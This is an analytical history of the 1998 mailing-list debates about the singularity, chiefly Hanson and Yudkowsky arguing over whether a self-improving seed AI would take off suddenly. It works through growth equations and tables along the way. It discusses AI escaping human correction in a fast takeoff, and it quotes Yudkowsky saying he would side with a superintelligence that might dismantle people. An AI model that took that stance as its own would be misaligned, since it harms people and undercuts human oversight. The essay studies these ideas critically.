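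Bostrom did not think that nanotechnology alone would produce a singularity. Progress would be very fast by the standards of 1998, but human engineers would face huge design problems, and several years would probably pass before they made most things with nanotechnology. Vinge agreed, and expected progress in such a world to level off as its tools became too complex for their designers. Bostrom found superintelligence without nanotechnology more promising. It could not turn the Earth into a giant computer within days, but it might make the world radically different in a very short time, especially if thoughts and experiences count as an important part of the world.

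On September 8 Bostrom posted what he called the nanotech-uploading argument. It was meant to get around the question that More and others had raised, of how anyone would get from a human-level mind to a better one. With nanotechnology, he argued, a merely faster mind would be enough:

1. In the first half of the twenty-first century, people develop a general assembler, a machine that can build almost anything from molecules.
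2. They use nanotechnology to upload humans.
3. They also build Drexler's design for a mechanical computer the size of a sugar cube, with a million times the processing power of a human brain.
4. They run the best human minds on such computers. After one day, each mind has experienced more than two thousand years.
5. In that time the uploads almost certainly design better computers. They control a molecular laboratory that works at molecular speed, so they need not wait for humans to test anything.
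6. With enough raw materials, they build the new computers and the machines to gather more materials.

All this could happen in less than 24 hours, according to Bostrom. The singularity might come before uploading, but it would come no later.

The figure in step 4 is correct, since a million days is about 2,700 years. How much a mind could do in that time depends on how fast experiments run. To someone thinking a million times faster than a human, an hour-long experiment would seem to take 114 years. Manufacturing would also have to be fast. If the uploads started with one gram of self-copying machinery, its mass would have to double every 72 minutes to reach a tonne within the day. Bostrom's 24-hour timetable thus assumed very fast manufacturing as well as very fast thought. More had already conceded that physical change might be rapid if mature nanotechnology came first, so he and Bostrom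 disagreed less about what would follow from Bostrom's premises than about whether the technologies would arrive in that order.

Bryan Moss, another list member, raised several objections on September 10. He thought chaos played an important part in the brain, and that conventional computers were bad at simulating chaotic systems. They are bad at it if the goal is to predict exactly what a particular brain would do. But weather models produce realistic storms even when they get next month's weather wrong, and an upload could be a good engineer without having exactly the thoughts the original would have had.

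Moss also asked how many uploads it would take. He guessed that a lone human with unlimited time could not recreate the achievements of a society. Bostrom had written of "brains" in the plural without giving a number, and processing power that goes to more minds leaves less speed for each:

| Uploads sharing one sugar-cube computer | Speed of each, compared with a human | Time each experiences in a day |
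|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 times | 2,700 years |
| 1,000 | 1,000 times | 2.7 years |
| 1,000,000 | the same | 1 day |

A society of a thousand people that lasted 2,700 years would need a thousand sugar cubes, which would fit in a shoebox. The hardware is therefore a small obstacle if one accepts the rest of the argument. It might be harder to find a thousand different people who were willing to be uploaded and whose society would stay sane and cooperative for that long.

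Moss's last objection was potentially the most damaging. He suggested that if minds depended on some unusual kind of hardware, precise timing might be essential, and uploads might have to run at the same speed as everyone else. That would eliminate the two thousand years entirely. Neither he nor Bostrom had evidence about this.

In a parallel thread Yudkowsky objected that uploading would need such advanced nanotechnology that someone would long since have turned the Earth into "a boiling puddle of goo". McCluskey replied that Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who worked on nanotechnology, had a fairly convincing sketch of how to upload a brain with almost no new technology, and that the main thing missing was money. His reply makes uploading more plausible, but it also weakens the case for Bostrom's timetable. A brain uploaded without nanotechnology would run on ordinary computers, at first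 perhaps more slowly than the original, and would speed up only over years as the hardware improved.

Bostrom's argument also depends on whether speed can make up for quality. He returned to this question on September 14 and doubted that there was a sharp line between a mind that was merely faster and one that was better. If a computer could run the better mind, humans could in principle work through its calculations step by step. This would be impossible in practice, because at one operation a second, and using Yudkowsky's figure for the power of a brain, a person would need about three billion years to reproduce one second of human thought. Bostrom therefore accepted that it might be least misleading to call such minds qualitatively superior, especially since their processing power would let them find better methods quickly.

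Hanson had himself argued in *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994), an article for *Extropy*, that uploads might bring "a sharp transition" to a world that they dominated, with rapid copying, falling wages and rising total wealth. But on September 11 he explained that he had not responded to Bostrom because Vinge "explicitly disavows" the idea. Vinge denied this a few days later, though he allowed that Hanson might remember his words better than he did. Vinge liked that uploading avoided most people's reasons for thinking AI impossible. He wrote that the simplest form of uploading would only make the uploads faster and leave them much the same inside, but the rest of the world would still face a kind of superhumanity.

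### A slow stage and a sudden end

Yudkowsky's symposium comment combines a soft takeoff with a hard one. He presented its claims as "facts" about what happens to every intelligent species in the cosmos, though nobody had observed a single case, and added that English had no word for "informed guess".

In his account, a singularity begins with the Horizon, when the first person or machine with superhuman ability, perhaps in only one field, starts "complicating history". Progress accelerates, society comes under strain, and the threat of war fought with nanotechnology makes nuclear war look sane. This stage can last a generation. The second stage, which he called Transcendence, starts when someone writes a seed AI, a program that can improve itself. He wrote that this stage "can take a fraction of a second", even if the seed is far less capable than a human.

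Finney pointed out on the list that the singularity in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* seemed to come from people joining their minds together, without advanced AI. Yudkowsky agreed that Vinge's fiction had started there, but he thought enhancing humans would be slow because people must first improve the technology that then improves them. The surgical methods he had in mind would take years and work best if they began in infancy. If each generation had to grow up for twenty years before it could improve the methods for the next, three rounds would take sixty years. An AI that edits its own code can start the next round as soon as it finishes the last.

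Yudkowsky did not expect many rounds of the slow process. He told the list that the first enhanced humans would simply create AIs, because it is easier to design a new mind than to untangle one that evolved. He was right that AI would come before much enhancement of human brains. But he expected its programmers to understand what the brain does and write that as a program, using neural networks only as a last resort. Developers have instead relied on neural networks, and training a new one can take months.

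A fraction of a second is very short even by Yudkowsky's own 1996 estimates, which imply that the computing power of the time would do as much work in half a second as a brain does in five millionths of a second. The seed AI would need either vastly better hardware or software so efficient that it made the comparison with brains meaningless. Yudkowsky expected large gains from both, but he estimated neither in his comment. He wrote that he would have given a 5 percent chance of a singularity when Douglas Lenat ran EURISKO, a program from around 1980 that could revise some of its own rules.

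His view is hard to test in advance because it has two stages. During the Horizon, growth would speed up and institutions would struggle to adapt, much as More and Hanson expected, so decades of gradual change would not be evidence against a sudden end.

They also led Yudkowsky to disagree with Vinge about safety. Vinge wanted a slow transition so that people could influence it. Yudkowsky thought wars would happen during the slow stage, and that a quick singularity through AI would avoid them. Slow and sudden transitions both carry real dangers. If the Horizon carried a 1 percent risk of a catastrophic war each year, the risk over 25 years would be about 22 percent. A sudden transition would avoid most of that risk, but it would leave people no chance to correct a mistake in the AI. Yudkowsky admitted he didn't know whether a superintelligence would improve people or take them apart for their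 atoms, and he warned readers that if it came to a choice, he would side with the superintelligence.

Yudkowsky had argued that the singularity was both good and practically inevitable. Vinge felt "great emotional resonance" with this comment and took that as a reason for caution, noting that many successful ideologies had combined those two claims, whether or not they were true. He added that the claims are sometimes true, and that people should compare events with their scenarios as the events unfolded.

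### "O.K. Uncle"

Hanson had centered the discussion on Vinge, hoping to get one set of claims clear enough to examine. By September 11 he was losing patience. He told Yudkowsky he would settle for a consensus that Vinge had not supported his claims with a coherent analysis, if Vinge could not or would not defend them. Yudkowsky answered that Vinge was busy and that a supporter's analysis should count too. He wrote that he was asking about a real event in Earth's future, while Hanson was treating the singularity as a concept in Vinge's mind.

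Hanson also asked why he could find no coherent published analysis in favor of explosive growth if so many people agreed on it. McCluskey doubted that there were so many. He thought that at most half a dozen people met Yudkowsky's standard of expertise, and that some of them might never have encountered an informed critic.

On September 15, Vinge ranked a very hard takeoff as the most likely outcome but gave Hanson no new reason to think so. "O.K. Uncle," Hanson replied, giving up. He wrote that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans. Hanson added that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon this would happen and how fast the changes would follow, but was "not willing to elaborate on or defend them". Hanson thought Drexler had done the same with nanotechnology, writing at length about what was possible while keeping his views on speed mostly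 private.

The complaint was fair to what Vinge had written, but a little harsh, since he had warned that teaching might keep his replies short. He had offered one analogy for a fast transition and had not developed it when Hanson questioned it. But by choosing to stick to Vinge, Hanson set aside the explicit steps he was asking for, which Bostrom had already supplied. When Vinge wrote to the list again on September 19, he explained why he preferred the word "singularity" to "horizon".

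## Hanson and Yudkowsky on self-improving AI, 1998

Hanson had a longer argument with Yudkowsky, who, unlike Vinge, kept answering. It started on September 7, ran through two main threads on the list, and stalled three weeks later. They argued about what would happen once an AI began to improve its own program. By the end they had agreed on a set of equations for this, but not on whether the equations implied a sudden takeoff.

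### "Sharp snaps and bottlenecks"

Yudkowsky began by answering More's doubt that an AI of human ability would soon become superhuman, which he thought was the best objection in the symposium. He had tried to answer it by writing down the properties of a seed AI that would matter, but realized that his notes should be a separate essay, which became "Coding a Transhuman AI".

In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) described a seed AI by its power, efficiency and intelligence. Power is raw computing speed, and efficiency is how much intelligence the program gets from it. A more intelligent AI can write better code, which frees up computing power that it can use to become more intelligent still. If each round of improvement yields less than the one before, the AI eventually stops improving, or has "bottlenecked" in Yudkowsky's term. If each gain leads to another at least as large, the AI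 has reached what he called the Transcend Point.

Yudkowsky (1998) posted a version of his argument to the list as *Human AI to superhuman*. He expected an AI to stall somewhere below human ability and then pass it in one "snap", which would end only when the AI was intelligent enough to create something like nanotechnology. His precedent was EURISKO, Lenat's program that revised some of its own rules but could not invent new subjects to work on. Yudkowsky thought a seed AI would get stuck in a similar place. He guessed that the snap would come when the AI understood its own architecture, meaning the overall plan of its program, and could design new parts instead of only tuning the ones it had.

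More had imagined a human-level AI as roughly equal to a human researcher. Yudkowsky thought such a machine would already be far ahead of people, because it would combine human judgment with a computer's speed at routine work. He imagined joining the chess champion Garry Kasparov to Deep Blue, so that Kasparov could wonder where to put a queen and the computer would examine a million moves in a fraction of a second. He also thought an AI might perceive program code as directly as people perceive shapes.

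He also took More's side for several paragraphs, arguing that all humans have roughly the same intelligence and that this might mark a barrier that would stop AIs too. Yudkowsky answered that genes, not human intelligence, wire human brains, so the barrier might apply only to what genes can design.

The speed of takeoff also depended on how efficiently the first AI used its hardware. If clumsy programming meant that a crude AI needed a hundred times the power of a brain, an AI that learned to be as efficient as a brain could run its old mind on 1 percent of its hardware and use the rest to become smarter. But if the programmers were very efficient, an AI might reach human level on a tenth of a brain's power and have little waste left to remove. It could then stay at human level for years, while hardware power doubled two or three more times. Yudkowsky thought ten years was the upper limit.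 A ten-year wait at human level would count as a soft takeoff by today's definition, even if the AI's final rise in intelligence took only an afternoon.

In his first reply, Hanson asked where these conclusions came from, if not from other cases in which intelligence had grown. He thought human history held three lessons. Smarter creatures can make any given improvement more easily, but they have usually made the easy ones already. Whole economies improve together, rather than single creatures improving alone. Easy, large improvements are very rare, so most growth comes from many small ones. He asked why an isolated seed AI should find a long series of easy, large improvements when nothing else had.

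Yudkowsky answered on September 8, "Basically, 'I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work.'" His main claim was that a seed AI would move by "sharp snaps and bottlenecks" and would improve slowly only if people helped it or gave it more computing power. He reasoned that each gain in intelligence either produces enough extra efficiency to sustain further improvement or doesn't.

Suppose an AI with an ability of 100 gains 10 points, and each gain enables another half as large. The gains add up to 20 points, and the AI stops at 120. If each gain is 90 percent as large as the last, it stops at 200. If each is 99 percent as large, it stops at 1,100, and if each is as large as the last, it never stops. So there are many outcomes between a stall and an explosion, but when each gain is nearly as large as the last, a small change in that ratio changes the result enormously. The calculation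 doesn't show how fast the AI improves, because each gain could take a second or a century.

### Big insights and small ones

Yudkowsky claimed that existing AI programs already advanced in jumps separated by long stalls. He saw the history of AI as a few "big wins", insights that each brought a large gain, among a great many useless failures. He named five big wins: the speech program HEARSAY II, David Marr's theory of vision, neural networks, the analogy-making program Copycat, and EURISKO. He allowed an exception for cases where researchers had the right principles but too little computing power, which he said was why voice recognition had improved slowly.

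Hanson, who had worked in AI research before he turned to economics, wrote on September 10 that if half a dozen insights accounted for most of AI's progress, they should fit on one short page, and anyone who understood that page should be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. In fact, becoming a good AI programmer took years of reading and experience. He added that Lenat himself had drawn the opposite lesson from EURISKO, that researchers had found most of the big wins and now had to collect huge numbers of small pieces of knowledge. This was the purpose of Lenat's next project, Cyc.

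Yudkowsky wrote the page that evening, with one sentence for each insight. He wrote, for example, that neural networks capture a pattern in many small, trainable elements, so a programmer doesn't have to spell it out. He argued that two sentences could also state the essential insight of general relativity, though understanding them took years. He wrote of Cyc, "Lenat's wrong." He said that the project had failed all its major goals, and that Lenat had therefore succeeded with one big insight and then failed with many small ones.

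The relativity example supports Hanson's position more than Yudkowsky's. If two sentences take years to understand, most of the knowledge needed must lie outside them, and an AI would have to acquire that too. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection, arguing that relativity was one big insight into science, a very complex structure containing insights of every size. But if so, an AI that had the big insight could still be delayed by the smaller ones.

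Each of them turned out to be partly right. Yudkowsky's sentence about neural networks fairly describes the AI systems of 2026, and Cyc did not produce anything comparable. But the idea was already decades old in 1998, and building those systems took many smaller inventions and an enormous increase in computing power. Their development therefore resembled that of voice recognition, Yudkowsky's example of slow improvement. Lenat was right that AI needed a vast amount of everyday knowledge, but wrong that people would have to enter it by hand.

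John Clark, another list member, thought the size of the insights might not matter. He asked what would happen if AI needed a billion small ones but the rate of discovery increased astronomically. Hanson answered that he would first have to hear why the rate should increase that way. As Clark suggested, many small steps can still make a fast takeoff if they come quickly enough. A million improvements of a thousandth of a percent each, all made within a week, would multiply an AI's ability about 22,000 times.

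### Cro-Magnons and other comparisons

Yudkowsky also appealed to evolution. He thought species stayed much the same for long periods and then changed suddenly, a pattern biologists call punctuated equilibrium. His favorite example was the rise of the Cro-Magnons, early modern humans in Europe, which he called "a very sharp event".

Hanson answered that such events were short only by comparison with a million years. He also thought they were jumps in how fast things could grow, not in their level. The number of Cro-Magnons, for instance, had not increased a hundredfold in a few years. His own history of growth likewise contained sudden changes in growth rates but not in total output. He wrote that it suggested growth would speed up again, but was far from supporting "AI gods in a few weeks".

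Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was measuring the wrong thing. He argued that evolution had sharply raised the level of intelligence, which then raised the growth rates of culture and population but did not raise intelligence further. Both accounts can be true, since a jump in the level of one thing can cause a jump in the growth rate of another. But Yudkowsky's reply also makes the Cro-Magnons a poor guide to a seed AI, because they lacked the feedback loop that was supposed to make the AI's intelligence grow explosively.

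Hanson countered that human cultures were already as "self-enhancing" as anyone could wish. Human genes had hardly changed in 50,000 years, but cultures had changed a great deal, and a culture can alter itself by choosing what adults teach the young. Yudkowsky had distinguished a seed AI, in which "C" is optimized by "C", from humans, in which evolution optimizes something other than itself. Hanson's example weakens that distinction, since a society that invents writing or universities improves its own ability to invent. But it does not remove the distinction, because those inventions left the brain itself unchanged.

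Yudkowsky's most useful objection was about the choice of period. He wrote that there had been no big evolutionary gains since the Cro-Magnons, no big informational gains since the printing press, and no big computing gains since the transistor. Anyone who starts measuring just after a jump will find only slow change. Choosing a very long period is equally misleading, because almost any change looks sudden on a long enough timeline.

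By then Yudkowsky had stopped relying on such cases. He said he was simulating "a highly abstract system", in which progress depends on the thing that is progressing, rather than reasoning by analogy. He also said he would bet everything he owned that a real AI would not follow his equation, which he had written only to show what was wrong with other people's analogies. The next day he argued that people could debate the singularity either by examining how a specific AI design behaves or by setting one analogy against another, and that the second kind of debate could never be settled.

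Hanson tried to pin this down on September 17. Yudkowsky seemed to be the only person on the list willing to defend explosive growth, which Hanson defined as sudden, very rapid growth of the world economy. Hanson listed the processes that might serve as evidence:

- the evolution of life, the domestication of animals, and learning by people and animals
- the growth of cities and of the world economy, and the way companies adapt to new conditions
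- progress in science, in AI research and in computer hardware
- the record of particular programs that learn.

He asked which of them Yudkowsky would accept as relevant. "None, of course," Yudkowsky answered.

He added that he did not "know or care about" rapid economic growth. He was predicting that someone or something would create a superintelligence with a billion times a human's raw power, which people could call explosive growth if they liked. His concise version of the hypothesis was that intelligence would move very quickly from about five times the human level to nanotechnology and then to billions of times the human level. He wrote that the valid reasons for believing this were accessible only to people with technical knowledge.

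Hanson and Yudkowsky were therefore partly talking about different events. An AI in a laboratory could become far more intelligent than any person before any government statistic changed, and Hanson's economic history would be of little use in predicting that stage unless the AI depended on the wider economy. But the later stages of Yudkowsky's forecast, in which machines rebuild the physical world, would be economic growth by any measure.

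Yudkowsky was inconsistent in using the Cro-Magnons as an analogy on September 8 and forbidding all analogies on September 17, though he also applied the rule to analogies that helped him. Because nobody had built a seed AI, the rule also left his own design as the only evidence. He admitted that his theory was advanced enough to disprove other people's ideas but not to prove anything.

On September 23 they returned to the biological argument. Yudkowsky had cited new research by the biologist H. Allen Orr, which concluded that a few large mutations and many small ones drive adaptation. Hanson obtained the paper and found that it assumed a sudden change in the environment followed by a stable period. Under that assumption a species makes big moves first and then smaller ones as it approaches the new optimum, so the paper was not evidence that evolution proceeds in jumps. Yudkowsky answered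 that the evidence for jumps came from fossils, and that the paper only helped to explain them. He also conceded that punctuated equilibrium was not necessarily relevant to a seed AI. Curt Adams, another member, thought punctuated equilibrium was a poor model, because new species of fish may appear very quickly in African lakes but have much the same abilities as fish elsewhere.

Hanson thought Orr's model fitted AI research rather well. He said that researchers had found the big ideas early, and that big discoveries had since become rarer, except for some that had to wait for better hardware. No discovery, he said, had been large enough to make AI programs ten times as productive on average. Yudkowsky agreed with most of this as a description of the past, but was sure that some big improvements remained to be found.

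Hanson also told Yudkowsky that his confidence in his own untested designs was typical of young people new to AI. Yudkowsky, who had just turned 19, said he knew, and hoped his "Personal Improbability Field" was large enough to break the rule. His next argument did not depend on his designs or on undiscovered insights, and it became the subject of the rest of the debate. He said that an AI that could program would create positive feedback, which "generally turns even a smooth curve steep/flat".

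### Three quantities and three rates

The next morning, Hanson (1998) started a new thread, *AI big wins*, by pointing out that positive feedback was not new. People had long used their inventions to make more invention, and they had long been able to redesign AI programs. Neither fact obviously suggested a break with history.

Yudkowsky explained his position again, this time defining his terms. He defined power as raw computing speed, and optimization, his new name for efficiency, as the speed and size of the code. An AI that finds the same solution as another in the same time, but with half the processing power, is more optimized. He defined intelligence as the ability to do interesting things with code or to invent technologies such as nanotechnology. He admitted that this last definition was loose and suggested measuring performance on particular tasks, such as programming or predicting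 how proteins fold.

Hanson translated this into mathematics that afternoon. Let *P*, *O* and *I* stand for power, optimization and intelligence, and let *P*′, *O*′ and *I*′ be the rates at which they improve:

- *P*′ = *A*(*P*, *O*, *I*) if the AI spends all its time on better hardware
- *O*′ = *B*(*P*, *O*, *I*) if it spends all its time on tighter code
- *I*′ = *C*(*P*, *O*, *I*) if it spends all its time on becoming more intelligent.

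An AI that divides its time gets a proportional fraction of each rate. The functions *A*, *B* and *C* can be anything, so the model does not favor either side. In the model's terms, everyone accepted that all three quantities would affect one another but disagreed about how strongly.

Yudkowsky (1998) replied "Exactly" in *Fwd: AI big wins*. He had mistakenly sent the message only to Hanson and did not forward it to the list until October 1, a week after Hanson's answer to it had appeared there.

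Yudkowsky's one reservation about *A* was that it should count as zero until the AI could improve on human engineers' chips. A weak AI might be able to design slow, stupid chips, but they would be useless when engineers already had better ones. He expected the AI to improve on human work only near the end of the process, and until then hardware would stand still or double every eighteen months as usual. He based his case for a sudden takeoff on *B* and *C*, which concern software.

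Yudkowsky estimated that an AI might start with 10^13 operations a second, code about as efficient as a human's, and the ability to design program architectures. He thought it would become far more efficient than any human and intelligent enough to develop nanotechnology, all on the same hardware. Two years earlier he had put the human brain at 10^17 operations a second. On those figures, software alone would have to produce a superhuman mind on one ten-thousandth of a brain's computing power.

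Yudkowsky predicted how far the AI would get by adding up a series of gains in intelligence. With power and optimization fixed, an AI of intelligence *I* first gains *C*(*I*), and each later gain is *C* applied to the new level. A small total means the AI has bottlenecked, while a large one means a breakthrough. This is a reasonable way to test whether an AI gets stuck, but Yudkowsky numbered the steps without saying how long each one took, so the series cannot show how long a breakthrough would take.

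### Flat, sharp or in between

Hanson wanted a reason to think a breakthrough was plausible, not just possible. Yudkowsky answered with his boldest mathematical claim. He wrote that if an AI's progress depends on its current level, any reasonable formula gives a curve that is "either flat or sharp", meaning that the gains either die out or keep producing more gains.

His next example contradicted this. If technology improves in proportion to its current level, the result is what he called "the exponential growth we all know and love", a steady curve that is neither flat nor sharp. He thought this applied only while intelligence stayed constant, and that a more realistic model was *t*′ = *e*^*t*, in which technology *t* reaches infinity at a finite time.

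Hanson objected that calling a model more realistic was not an argument for it. Even if the formula had the right shape, it needed constants, and with some constants substantial growth would take centuries. Yudkowsky dropped the formula within an hour and a half, calling it "just as worthless" as his recursive Moore's Law. But he kept the claim about feedback, writing, "Intelligence is not a factor, it is the equation itself." He argued that enough intelligence would produce nanotechnology, which could turn the planet into a computer, and he considered that explosive growth.

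Hanson replied that this was a claim about eventual consequences, while he was asking about rates, such as how fast a civilization with nanotechnology would turn the planet into a computer. He added that many systems contain feedback without exploding. Yudkowsky insisted that he had done more than mention feedback, because he had described the series, and he saw no realistic way to get steady progress from it.

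Hanson then asked the central question of the exchange, "Why is a strongly convex C more realistic?" A function is *convex* if each extra point of intelligence adds more to the rate of improvement than the point before it, and *concave* if each adds less, though many functions are neither. Hanson explained that growth is slower than exponential if *C* is concave and faster if *C* is convex, though in the convex case it "may still be very slow for a long time".

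The growth formula in Sandberg's overview makes the difference concrete. Hold power and optimization fixed, start with *I* = 1, and let intelligence improve at the rate

*I*′ = 0.1 × *I*^*a* per year.

Every version starts by improving at 10 percent a year, and its later growth depends on the exponent *a*. The table shows how many years the AI takes to reach 10, 100 and 1,000 times its original level.

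| Exponent *a* | Shape of *C* | Years to 10 | Years to 100 | Years to 1,000 | Becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | concave | 43 | 180 | 612 | never |
| 0.9 | slightly concave | 26 | 58 | 100 | never |
| 1 | straight line | 23 | 46 | 69 | never |
| 1.1 | slightly convex | 21 | 37 | 50 | in year 100 |
| 1.5 | convex | 13.7 | 18 | 19.4 | in year 20 |

Yudkowsky had in mind the cases in the top and bottom rows. When *a* is 0.5, growth has slowed to about 0.3 percent a year by the time the AI reaches 1,000. When *a* is 1.5, the AI needs almost 14 years for its first tenfold gain and less than a year and a half for its third.

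The middle rows refute his claim that every reasonable curve is flat or sharp. When *a* is exactly 1, the AI doubles about every seven years forever. Growth eventually dies out at 0.9 and explodes at 1.1, but the two would be hard to tell apart for decades. The AI takes a century to improve a thousandfold in the first case and half a century in the second. Yudkowsky was right about what such curves do if they continue long enough, but many of them are fairly steady over the part that runs from human-level to vastly superhuman intelligence.

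Hans Moravec, the roboticist whose dates Finney had checked, worked through similar equations a few months later. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec 1999) assumes that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computer speed, and that computers produce knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed. This gives the same curve that Yudkowsky had proposed and abandoned. Moravec thought the first assumption was "surely too optimistic", because new inventions often replace old ones instead of multiplying their effect. He weakened it and was surprised by how far he could go before growth stopped becoming infinite. Growth was exponential if computing power rose only in proportion to knowledge, but still became infinite if it rose with the square of knowledge, and he could not work out where in between the change came. For simple powers like those in the table,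 it comes as soon as the exponent is above 1.

So an explosion does not need an exotic formula, but neither Moravec nor Yudkowsky had a measurement of the exponent.

The speed also depends on the 0.1 in the formula. If that rate applies per day instead of per year, every number in the table becomes a number of days, and the AI with the concave function improves a thousandfold in 612 days. If the rate is 0.01 per year, the AI with an exponent of 1.5 takes 194 years. Hanson's question about convexity was a good answer to the claim that feedback must lead to an explosion. But a hard takeoff could happen without a convex function if the machine worked fast enough, and Yudkowsky had a separate argument for expecting that.

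### Why a human pace would be a coincidence

On September 25, Yudkowsky ended a message about the series by saying that computers differ greatly from brains in speed, processing power and how they divide work between conscious thought and routine calculation. He thought it would be "a remarkable coincidence" if these differences slowed a major jump just enough for it to look to humans like steady improvement. He considered a process with no connection to human time much more likely to look motionless or instantaneous.

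He seems to have regarded this argument as an afterthought, but it is better than the claim it was attached to because it does not depend on the shape of any curve. Even a steady exponential looks vertical to people if it doubles every hour.

Suppose all anyone knew was that the improvement would take between one second and a billion years, with every tenfold range equally likely. About sixteen and a half such ranges fit between those limits, and two of them cover one year to a hundred years, so the chance of a pace that people would find gradual is about 12 percent. The chance that it would take less than a year is about 45 percent, and the chance that it would take more than a century is about 42 percent. The limits are arbitrary, but the calculation shows that the argument supports a stall about as well as it supports an explosion.

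The weak point is the assumption that the AI's pace has no connection to human time. Yudkowsky noticed this himself. He wrote that progress might be steady if human programmers were unable to work on things that happened on other timescales, but that the steadiness would then not be a coincidence.

Yudkowsky had said that a seed AI would improve slowly only through human intervention or added computing power. His own theory makes that exception more important than he allowed. On September 27 he described the development of such an AI as a series of runs. Each version would either achieve everything it was capable of within a few hours or slow down so much that it needed centuries. In either case the programmers would change something and try again. People watching from outside would therefore see improvement at a human pace for as long as the programmers kept running into bottlenecks, possibly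 for decades. They would then see either more of the same or one run that did not stop, and they might not be able to predict which from the earlier runs.

### The list of ideas

Yudkowsky answered the question about convexity by posting the same text again. He argued that an AI could not use one trick over and over, just as no one could compress all of Usenet, the internet discussion system, into a single byte by running a compression program repeatedly. He concluded that a small gain would lead to nothing further, while a big one would let the AI redesign itself and make more big gains.

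Hanson answered with a more detailed version of the easiest-first argument. He imagined an AI that always has a list of ideas to try and some notion of which are promising. Each idea either fails or makes the AI 10 percent better. As the AI improves, it can test and carry out each idea faster. But it tries the most promising ideas first, so it has to test more and more of them to find one that works. "So why should AI abilities get better faster than the problems get harder?" Hanson asked. Abilities in computer hardware had not improved faster than the problems got harder.

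Yudkowsky wrote, "Now *that's* the kind of argument I wanted to hear!" Hanson pointed out that he had already made this argument in his first comment on Vinge.

The exponent *a* in the table depends on how quickly improvements get harder as the AI becomes more able. Suppose an AI that is ten times as able also works ten times as fast. If its next 10 percent gain is also ten times as hard as a 10 percent gain was before, gains continue at the same pace, and *a* is 1. If the next gain is about 32 times as hard, *a* is 0.5 and progress slows. If it is only about three times as hard, *a* is 1.5 and progress explodes. Hanson's premise that the problems get harder is true in all three cases.

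Yudkowsky accepted the list as a description of an AI at one level of intelligence. He agreed that progress would be easy at first and get harder later, as it had for EURISKO and for AM, Lenat's earlier program for exploring mathematics. But he thought the important question was whether the AI would reach the next level before its ideas ran out. He compared it to a climber on a ladder whose arms get longer with every rung. A climber who can reach the next rung may go all the way to the top, but one who still can't after several tries will probably hang there until somebody helps.

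Yudkowsky also tried to explain why human progress had been so steady. He argued that societies progress smoothly because they contain many ordinary researchers and a few geniuses. Geniuses grow old before their breakthroughs can build on one another, and no problem holds everyone up forever, because another genius comes along. He asked Hanson to imagine that all physicists had exactly the same ability. None of them would discover Newtonian gravity until they were all Newtons. They would then stay at that level, with no conservatism or politics to slow them down, until they all became Einsteins. Their progress would come in spurts. He thought an AI, as a single mind, would progress more like these physicists than like a human society.

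Yudkowsky's argument explains well why averages are smooth, but it works against him if an AI's ability has many separate parts. If a program's memory improved sharply one month, its planning the next and its grasp of physics the month after, its total ability would still rise fairly evenly. Yudkowsky admitted that an AI was not necessarily a single, uniform intelligence. Hanson's second lesson from history, that growth is social, raises the same difficulty, because many different AIs working together would also be a society.

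Hanson replied that the ladder changed nothing, because programmers also have a list of ideas for redesigning an AI's architecture and try the best ones first. In another message that at first reached only Hanson, Yudkowsky said he meant the levels that the AI pushed *itself* through, not the ones its programmers tried. After each jump in intelligence, the AI could draw up a new list of ideas. If it couldn't, the jump had been too small and the AI had bottlenecked. He thought any single list probably behaved as Hanson said, but the interaction between the list and the thinker had "the potential to result in explosive growth".

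This was Yudkowsky's best answer to the easiest-first argument. A student who runs out of ideas in arithmetic may learn algebra and find a new set of easy problems. In the example, new lists slow the rise in difficulty and so raise the exponent, but not necessarily above 1.

On September 28 Hanson complained that they were "going in circles". He granted that an AI could add to its list and rank the items again as it improved. But he said the same was true of many of the other learning processes he had named, and they had rarely grown faster than exponentially. He wrote that there was always a potential for explosive growth, and asked whether anyone had *arguments* that this case should be different.

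Hanson's own work supports that reply less than it seems to. Scientists and companies do revise their lists as they learn, and they have usually produced steady growth over a few decades. But over Hanson's full economic history, which includes two great speedups, the economy grew faster than exponentially, although this took thousands of years. Humans kept finding new lists, and some were much better than the old ones. This still doesn't support a takeoff within weeks, which would require each new list to be very good and to arrive very quickly.

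### Who had to prove what

Each man thought the other was making the surprising claim. Hanson wrote that abstract equations could explode but that such systems were "very rare in practice", and that Yudkowsky therefore had to explain why the future would resemble them. Yudkowsky had asked in his second message what reason there could be to expect a slow, smooth path, since that contradicted everything he knew about complex systems.

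Hanson said that he had not seen a coherent argument for Yudkowsky's claim, and stated explicitly that he was not calling it false. This was the easier position to defend, and on that narrow point he was right. Yudkowsky had to show that new ideas would come faster than problems got harder, and that each round of self-improvement would be short. He offered a formula that he withdrew the same day, a series with no times in it, and a design that nobody had built. When he asked how much of "Coding a Transhuman AI" Hanson had actually read, Hanson said he had read all of it, so Yudkowsky could not blame the objection on a failure to read it.

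To show that a self-improving AI would in fact develop gradually, Hanson would have had to establish that the difficulty of redesigning a mind rises at least as fast as the ability of the mind doing it. His clearest example, computer hardware, shows how quickly the problems got harder but little about how much a better mind would help. He also gave no reply on the list to the argument from coincidence. Answering it would have required him to explain what tied an AI's pace to human time.

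Measurements of the three functions might have settled the dispute, but in 1998 no program could improve itself for long enough to provide any. Hanson and Yudkowsky publicly debated recursive self-improvement again ten years later. Yudkowsky proposed in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that people on all sides draw curves showing how much further improvement they expected from each investment in intelligence, and say which curves were inconsistent with history. This is close to what Hanson wanted when he asked about the shape of *C*.

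## The same argument in the takeoff debates, 1999 to 2014

A year after the list debate, Yudkowsky came close to Hanson's view of how much work an AI would take. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) argued that a mind was "too complex to be developed by any one project" with realistic funding. He wanted to release the core of an AI as free, open software, like Linux, and to promote it first as a tool for writing and debugging code. Volunteers and companies around the world would then improve it. Only the last step would be local, when his group ran the finished seed AI on rented supercomputers.

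He soon changed his mind. After his nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, was created in July 2000, he added a note saying that a private team might do all the work, with the open industry as a fallback. He attributed the change to a better understanding of seed AI, but the institute never built a seed AI. He had also denied that "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware" could produce a mind, yet that phrase describes the AI systems of 2026 better than his plan does.

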